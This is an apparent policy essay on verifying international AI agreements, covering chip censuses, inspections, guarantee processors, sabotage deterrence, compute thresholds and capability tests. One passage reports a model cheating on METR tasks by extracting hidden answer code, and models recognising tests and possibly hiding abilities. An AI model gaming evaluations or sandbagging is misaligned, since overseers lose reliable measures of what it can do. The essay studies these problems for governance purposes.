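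That demonstration relied on confidential computing, a feature of some current chips that shields data even from the machine's owner. Harack thinks the technology is good enough for commercial models, but its designers did not build it to withstand attacks by the United States or China.

People can supply evidence that devices miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), lists six largely independent ways to check an agreement. Three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The other three use features inside chips, devices on the network, and sensors such as power meters. Whistleblower schemes need little preparation, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

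| Method | What it can detect | What it reveals | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip registry** | Missing or stockpiled chips | Amount and place of computing power | In part, through customs and company records |
| **Location checks** | Chips moved to another region | Approximate location | Nearly; some current chips could support them |
| **Power and heat** | Large data centres | Size of a site and how busy it is | Yes, but only roughly |
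| **Inspectors** | Extra chips or tampering at a known site | Whatever the inspectors see | Yes |
| **Whistleblowers and interviews** | Any violation that staff know about | Possibly anything staff know | Yes, with uncertain results |
| **Sensors beside chips** | Undeclared work | Timing and broad type of work | Tested on a single chip |
| **Network records** | Work that doesn't match its declaration | Little, if the check takes place in a neutral data centre | The parts exist, but not a full system |
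| **Rerun training records** | A false account of how a model was trained | Little, if the neutral data centre is secure | At the research stage |
| **Guarantee processors in or beside chips** | A broken rule, which they could also block | Only the answer, if the design is secure | No |

### A worked example: one cluster and one limit

Suppose two governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. One of them has declared a cluster of 20,000 chips and wants to prove that the cluster stayed within the limit for 90 days.

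Inspectors first compare the chips' serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records, then examine a random sample for tampering. If someone had altered 1 per cent of the chips, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

Next, they work out the most the cluster could have computed. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second, the total is

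20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 × 90 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶

That is above the limit, so counting the chips is not enough. With 10,000 chips, the total would be about 0.8 × 10²⁶, and the count alone would prove that no model trained from scratch in those 90 days had exceeded the limit.

For the larger cluster, the operator must show that at least 0.6 × 10²⁶ calculations, or about 36 per cent of the cluster's capacity, did not go into any one model. It declares every job, including the time chips spent serving customers or idle. Sensors check the declared hours, and network devices store codes for the data. The operator sends its records to the neutral data centre, where software reruns random pieces of the declared work and compares the results with the stored codes. If everything matches, the remaining capacity is too small to have trained a forbidden model.

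The rival government receives a finding of compliance without seeing the model. But the government does learn how many chips the cluster has, and possibly how its owner divides them between training and serving customers.

The inspectors must also carry the total over from one period to the next. Otherwise a developer could train a model to just below the limit, wait for the next 90-day period and then continue training it.

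Baker and colleagues divide checking limits on AI into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared work took place as described, that it obeyed the rule, that the known clusters did nothing else, and that no secret clusters exist. A cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. If they have a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation in the declared cluster but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a secret cluster, the system is about 30 per cent reliable.

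### Undeclared chips

A secret cluster of 20,000 chips, running at 40 per cent of full speed, could reach the example's limit in about five months, and the declared cluster's records would not show it. Nuclear inspectors discovered the same weakness in Iraq.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking chips, because secret data centres appear difficult to find directly. Inspectors would begin with a census of chips. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the census should cover most chips fairly easily, because a few companies own most of them. But a government could claim that some chips had been lost, or order companies to falsify their records.

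Even a good census could miss enough chips to matter. Suppose the world had 10 million advanced chips and the census missed 1 per cent. The missing 100,000 would be enough for five clusters like the one in the example, if one government held them all. Some chips have already evaded export controls. Aarne and Petrie report that widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds when the United States tightened its rules in October 2023.

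The missing chips might not need to be in one place. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Aarne and Petrie doubt that developers could ever train the most powerful models of the day across large numbers of home computers.

Intelligence agencies would therefore have to look for other signs, such as unexplained buildings or AI researchers who suddenly change their habits. A state that hides a cluster has to conceal the building and keep its builders, suppliers and engineers quiet. This makes detection more likely, but nobody has measured by how much.

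### Guarantees built into hardware

Aarne and Petrie propose putting a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a sealed enclosure. This "guarantee processor" would monitor the chip's instructions and data. It could report, without revealing the model, that a training run had stayed below a limit, or it could stop the run. If someone opened the enclosure, the processor would erase its secret keys or disable the chip.

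Rivals would have to trust the guarantee processor, and each would suspect the other of adding a back door. They could design it together and justify every choice. Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the chip would run only if the two agreed. Inspectors would also take apart finished devices chosen at random. If they tested one in every 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices.

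Governments could use this hardware in two kinds of agreement. Under a verification-based agreement, the chips only report what they have done, so a state can break the rules at any time if it accepts that others will find out. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block operations that would break the rules, and nobody can change the rules without the consent of other members.

It may seem that rules a chip cannot break would make the more stable agreement. Aarne and Petrie argue that the opposite is more likely. In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of two states and winning an unrestricted race is worth W. Losing the race is worth nothing, and neither is a catastrophe, which has probability c if they race. A state that secretly breaks the agreement first wins with probability p. It gains nothing by cheating as long as

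W × (1 − c) × p < 1

If W = 1.5 and c = 10 per cent, the agreement is stable while p is below 74 per cent, so a state would need almost three-to-one odds of winning before it broke the agreement. If W = 2, the threshold falls to 56 per cent.

Fast detection matters because it keeps p close to 50 per cent. Under a verification-based agreement, a state that discovers cheating can drop the limits at once. Under a ruleset-based agreement, its own chips still enforce the limits while the cheater, who has found a way around them, pulls ahead, which makes p higher and the agreement less stable. The exception would be a technology so decisive that a few hours of cheating could settle the race, which Aarne and Petrie do not consider plausible at present.

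When a verification-based agreement collapses, both states still have all their chips and can immediately use them for whatever the agreement prohibited.

The thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that losing is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather lose to a rival than be destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.5, the 74 per cent threshold would fall to about 61 per cent. They also assume a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, partly because governments that saw little risk would not be negotiating. So the model shows that an agreement could be stable if governments are worried enough, but it can't show whether they are.

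A large lead also makes a state less willing to join. If a state thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning an open race and W is 1.5, it gains from the agreement only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above about 17 per cent. The trailing state might have to offer it concessions on something else.

### After detection

In his 1961 article "After Detection—What?", the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that detecting violations is not enough to deter them, because a government considering cheating also weighs how the other side would respond. The radar at Krasnoyarsk and the Russian 9M729 missile illustrate his point, since Washington detected each and then spent years arguing over its response.

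With AI, disputes would probably begin over what the evidence means. A sensor alarm might mean secret training, a faulty sensor or a job that someone forgot to declare. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond in steps. They could ask for an explanation, investigate one site, demand closer monitoring, and then require the cluster to pause while they investigate further. A refusal could itself count as a breach, as it can in nuclear inspections.

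The culprit might also be a company acting without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues propose requiring cloud providers and governments to report violations on their territory. A government would normally discover these before foreign inspectors did, so its silence would suggest it was involved.

Once a breach is clear, the simplest response is for the other state to resume development. This threat is credible because that state would want to catch up anyway. But resuming development restarts the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, and it works poorly if the violator is already far ahead. A state might therefore overlook a small violation, and a rival that expected this could commit several.

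Sanctions and export controls are milder and easier to reverse. They deter much less if a government already uses them for other purposes, as happened with the 2015 pledge on commercial hacking after American tariffs took effect. The United States already restricts China's access to AI chips, so it has less left to threaten. It could instead ease some of those restrictions as part of an agreement and restore them after a breach, much as the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed sanctions to return.

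Chips could also enforce the penalty. Ansari describes designs for chips that slow to 1 per cent of their normal performance, or stop, when a digital licence expires. Inspectors could refuse to renew the licences of missing chips. But whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's AI industry, and many states would find that unacceptable. Requiring several governments to agree on each shutdown would reduce the danger of abuse, but would also let an ally of the cheating country block the penalty.

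### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher response in *Superintelligence Strategy*. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyber attacks and, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected this. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

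The proposal answers Iklé's question without requiring a treaty, inspectors or new chips. It also suits cases where waiting is dangerous, because a state that resumed its own research after a breach might already be too late.

The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison between the sabotage proposal and nuclear deterrence. In nuclear deterrence, a government threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Under the sabotage proposal, it would have to attack first, because it judged that a rival's research was about to succeed. Harack and colleagues doubt that spying and hacking can provide reliable, continuous access to what a rival's data centres are computing. A government could therefore bomb a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. The victim might treat an attack on its territory as an act of war and retaliate.

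Sabotage might also achieve little. A developer with copies of its model elsewhere could resume work after losing one building, and the threat gives it a reason to spread out its chips and hide them.

An incentive to hide data centres from sabotage would damage other ways of checking AI. A list of declared data centres would help inspectors but also show attackers where to strike. The superpowers shared the locations of their nuclear bases, but each could still retaliate if the other attacked them. A state whose main AI sites were vulnerable might prefer to declare nothing. But the fear of sabotage could also make inspections more attractive to a state with nothing to hide, because it could prove that its data centres were not worth attacking. Sabotage seems more useful as a last resort if an inspected agreement fails than as a replacement for one.

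### What could start now

Governments need no new technology to compare chip sales with customs records, meter large data centres, send inspectors to them or protect whistleblowers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* groups methods by the access they require. Satellite imagery and spying require little or no help from the inspected state, while inspections require its approval.

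Those tools could support an agreement to declare all large data centres, or a cap on the number of chips at each site. A low enough cap can rule out a large training run without anyone inspecting code, as the example of 10,000 chips showed. But it would also restrict harmless uses, and owners might link several sites to get around it.

Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules about what a data centre computes, but could after five years of serious effort. Devices on networks might take several months to design, build and install, although the cost and difficulty at scale are still unknown. New features inside chips would take several years. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chips that count their own calculations, and another four years for them to spread widely. If chipmakers started at the end of 2026, the chips would become common sometime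 between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Few cost estimates exist. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be no more than states already accept for nuclear safeguards, if inspectors cover only large-scale AI development in data centres. The estimate excludes the cost of designing new hardware and of any computing power that hardware uses.

These timetables all assume that the work succeeds. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both the devices and the chip features until researchers have made substantial progress. Ansari recommends combining inspections with hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, and considers perfect protection the wrong goal. Limits on AI in weapons would be even harder to check, and Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of them even after five years.

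## Can agreements keep up with the pace of AI?

A compute threshold is a rule triggered by the number of calculations (FLOP) used to train a model. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations, so a developer can stay below the threshold and still build a model that governments wanted to prevent. Chips that could help check compliance by counting their own calculations may not be common until the 2030s, and by then a threshold set today would allow more capable models than it does now. Governments could tie commitments to test results instead, but the newest models are becoming too capable for the tests to measure.

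### How a compute threshold loosens

Suppose governments ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP because they consider a model trained with that much compute too dangerous. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer can match that model after two years with

10²⁶ / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At sixfold a year, the figure is 10²⁶ / 6², or about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The number of chips needed falls in proportion. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes about 12,900 chips running at full speed, if each performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second, as in the earlier cluster example.

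| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute that matches the banned model after two years | Chips needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| **3-fold** | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,400 |
| **6-fold** | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 360 |
| **10-fold** | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 130 |
| **60-fold** | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | 4 |

All of these training runs would comply with the ban.

The compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls each year, but the rate is very uncertain. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute and found yearly reductions of between 2-fold and 400-fold. The median was about 10-fold, but the paper calls this method quite unreliable because it had so few data points.

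Progress may also come in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the switch to the transformer design that today's language models use. The gains were much smaller for small models. If the next large gain also comes from a single change, a threshold could work for several years and then fail within months.

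*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters or cover a very wide range from the start. The 100,000 chips missed by the world census in the earlier example would make about eight clusters able to reach the compute limit in 90 days. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, the same chips would make about 70 clusters able to train an equally capable model two years later. Barnett expects limits on compute to become unworkable at some point if this trend continues, for example once a single consumer chip is enough.

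Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem, which a cap on training doesn't limit. SALT I similarly left warheads uncapped. Barnett thinks restraining AI for more than a few months would also require restricting some AI research. Those restrictions would be much harder to check than the number of chips, since inspectors would have to interview researchers about their work and look for secret state programmes.

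### When models outgrow the tests

A limit on what a model can do would not loosen as training became more efficient, but it would require a reliable measure of ability. One of the best-known measures is METR's "time horizon". METR times skilled people on software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how an agent's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

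METR's original chart showed the time horizons of AI systems doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, officials who met annually would face systems with horizons eight times longer than at their last meeting. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A 10 per cent error either way in the four-month figure would put the yearly increase between about 6.6-fold and 10-fold.

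The horizon of any one model is much less certain. To measure it, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If two governments had agreed to act when a model reached 24 hours, one could have used this result to argue for action and the other to argue against it.

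In May 2026 METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It released a set with much longer tasks in November. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure. Longer tasks also take a lot of work to calibrate, because someone has to work on them for days or weeks.

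Models can distort the results too. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such cases. According to OpenAI's safety document, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the later GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor did. A model that recognises a test might behave better during the test than in use, or hide an ability that would trigger a restriction.

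The tests may also overstate what AI can do. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real research than on the tests, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. So their 50 per cent horizon on this work was probably a few hours, well below the 12 hours METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February.

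OpenAI's figures support Naam's claim about how capable agents are more clearly than the claim about how fast they are improving. In October the agents completed 35 per cent of tasks lasting four to eight hours, a higher rate than in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could do at a fixed success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months. If it were doubling every four months, it would have grown about 3.4 times, but the task categories are too broad to show whether it did. Naam's claim of slow growth is about tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time, and reliability may well be improving more slowly.

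### A trigger set at a factor of two

Numerical triggers are hard to apply. Anthropic, for example, counts a model as "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on a set of benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be above or below 2.

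The measured acceleration also depends on the comparison period. METR compared recent progress with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, while Anthropic's test uses the pace from 2018 to 2024. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR warned the earlier pace may have been unusually low, which would make the acceleration look larger. The benchmark tasks are also easy to check, so the results may overstate how much the models have improved at other work.

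In August Anthropic published a document saying that AI was making its research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which the central estimate was just below 2 and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from METR's study that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

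The dispute involved one cooperative company, which gave outsiders unusual access to its data. Two rival governments would have less data and more reason to choose the interpretation that suited them.

### Less warning and more parties

Public tests cover released models, but companies may keep their most capable models internal for months before release. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. The first had existed for at least three months when METR published its findings on 5 November. If horizons double every four months, they grow by about 70 per cent in three months. Including unreleased models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9, so outsiders seeing only public models would have underestimated it.

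AI-assisted research could shorten the warning further. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, and attributed most of the current speed-up to the use of AI. If AI also doubled the pace of gains in training efficiency, a threefold yearly improvement would become ninefold, because two years of progress would fit into one. After two years, a developer could match the 10²⁶ FLOP model with about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10²⁵. This is only an illustration, because METR measured gains on benchmarks, not in training efficiency.

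Governments have to choose between a trigger that applies early and one that measures capability accurately. A compute threshold applies before training starts, but the capability that a given amount of compute produces changes over time. A capability test can be run only once a model exists. Barnett argues that this may be too late, because nobody can prove that a developer has deleted every copy of the model. Even during training, there are many copies on many chips.

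Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, anyone with a few suitable chips can run it. An agreement between a few leading companies can therefore delay the spread of a capability only for as long as open models lag behind the best closed ones. If that lag were nine months, officials who reviewed their limits once a year could find that a capability they had restricted at one meeting was freely available before the next. For the limits to last longer, the developers of open models would have to join the agreement too.

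Selling access to closed models can also spread research ability. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first released model that OpenAI rated "High" for AI self-improvement. A company outside an agreement might use such a model to speed up its own research. However, the seller can monitor customers and cut them off, which is impossible with published weights.

### Terms that change with the technology

Governments can either let officials revise a compute threshold or write a rule that changes it automatically, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains. By 2024, the United States and the European Union had chosen a fixed number and left regulators to update it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends a review at least once a year. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) also proposes updating the rules for counting compute, since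 a developer might otherwise stay under a limit by leaving some work out of the total.

An automatic rule can lower the limit without a new decision, but it can do so at the wrong rate. If the limit falls threefold a year while the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold, the limit will be four times too loose after two years. If the rates are reversed, it will be four times too strict and will cover models that governments meant to permit. A sensible combination would be a limit that falls on a schedule unless a technical body changes it.

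The default matters most when the parties disagree. If every revision needs unanimous consent, a state that benefits from a loose limit can block any change. If the limit falls on an automatic schedule, a veto would not stop it from falling. The standing commission that handled disputes under the ABM Treaty is a partial model, but it met only about twice a year. At a four-month doubling time, horizons grow about 2.8-fold in six months and 1.7-fold in three, so a technical body would probably need to meet quarterly.

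Several indicators together are harder to evade than one. An agreement could combine training compute, results on secret tests and evidence of how much AI speeds up a developer's research. Suppose each indicator catches 70 per cent of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of harmless ones. If the indicators fail independently, acting when any one of them is triggered catches 97 per cent of dangerous models but raises false alarms for 27 per cent of harmless ones. Requiring two out of three catches 78 per cent, with false alarms for about 3 per cent. In practice the failures would overlap, because a model that recognises one test may recognise others. An agreement could also require extra safeguards when the evidence is unclear, as OpenAI did in August when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level.

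Short renewable terms would make it easier for governments to accept limits whose effects they can't predict. A state that regretted a one-year agreement could wait for it to end instead of cheating. But New START's expiry without a replacement shows the danger of a fixed end date. The parties could reduce this danger by letting the numerical limits expire while the duties to report and consult continued, or by keeping the old limits in force until they agreed on new ones.

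Continuous reporting would give the technical body information between reviews. Barnett recommends that governments require developers to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, and suggests that the United States and China exchange information on their main data centres and internal progress. OpenAI also thinks laboratories should have to publish indicators of how far AI is speeding up AI research.

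Frequent reports can still be unconvincing. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. For the November study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details risked giving others a roadmap to go faster.

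That reason is plausible, and it applies even more strongly between hostile governments. An assessor could tell a rival how fast progress is without revealing what is driving it, but the rival would then have to trust the assessor. Access for groups such as METR still depends on company policy, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right about openness late in a race, frequent news that two rivals are close could make both less careful unless they had also agreed to hold back.

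Rules of conduct avoid much of this difficulty. A promise to warn a government within hours that an AI agent has broken into its systems does not depend on how much compute was used to train the agent or how it scored on a test. Such rules need fewer revisions, though more capable agents may be better at hiding what they did. But governments that consider the next model too dangerous to train would still need a limit on training.

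### Would flexible terms only get weaker?

Each revision gives companies and governments a chance to ask for looser terms. Anthropic kept the right to revise its policy and then removed its promise to pause. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint as their power grows. They would also have reasonable arguments, since *Training Compute Thresholds* accepts that a limit may need to rise to keep covering only models that pose a given level of risk.

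But a fixed cap also weakens as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, leaving a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP unchanged for two years has the same effect as raising the original cap ninefold. No government has to defend that change, whereas under a flexible agreement, a government that wanted the looser limit would at least have to ask for it.

The parties could make the limit harder to loosen than to tighten. It could fall on schedule, while any increase would need the consent of all parties, published reasons and a delay of several months. This would not stop a government that was willing to leave the agreement. It might also discourage governments from joining, because each would be accepting future limits without knowing how much they would harm its interests. A state that was falling behind would have the most to fear from a limit that kept tightening.
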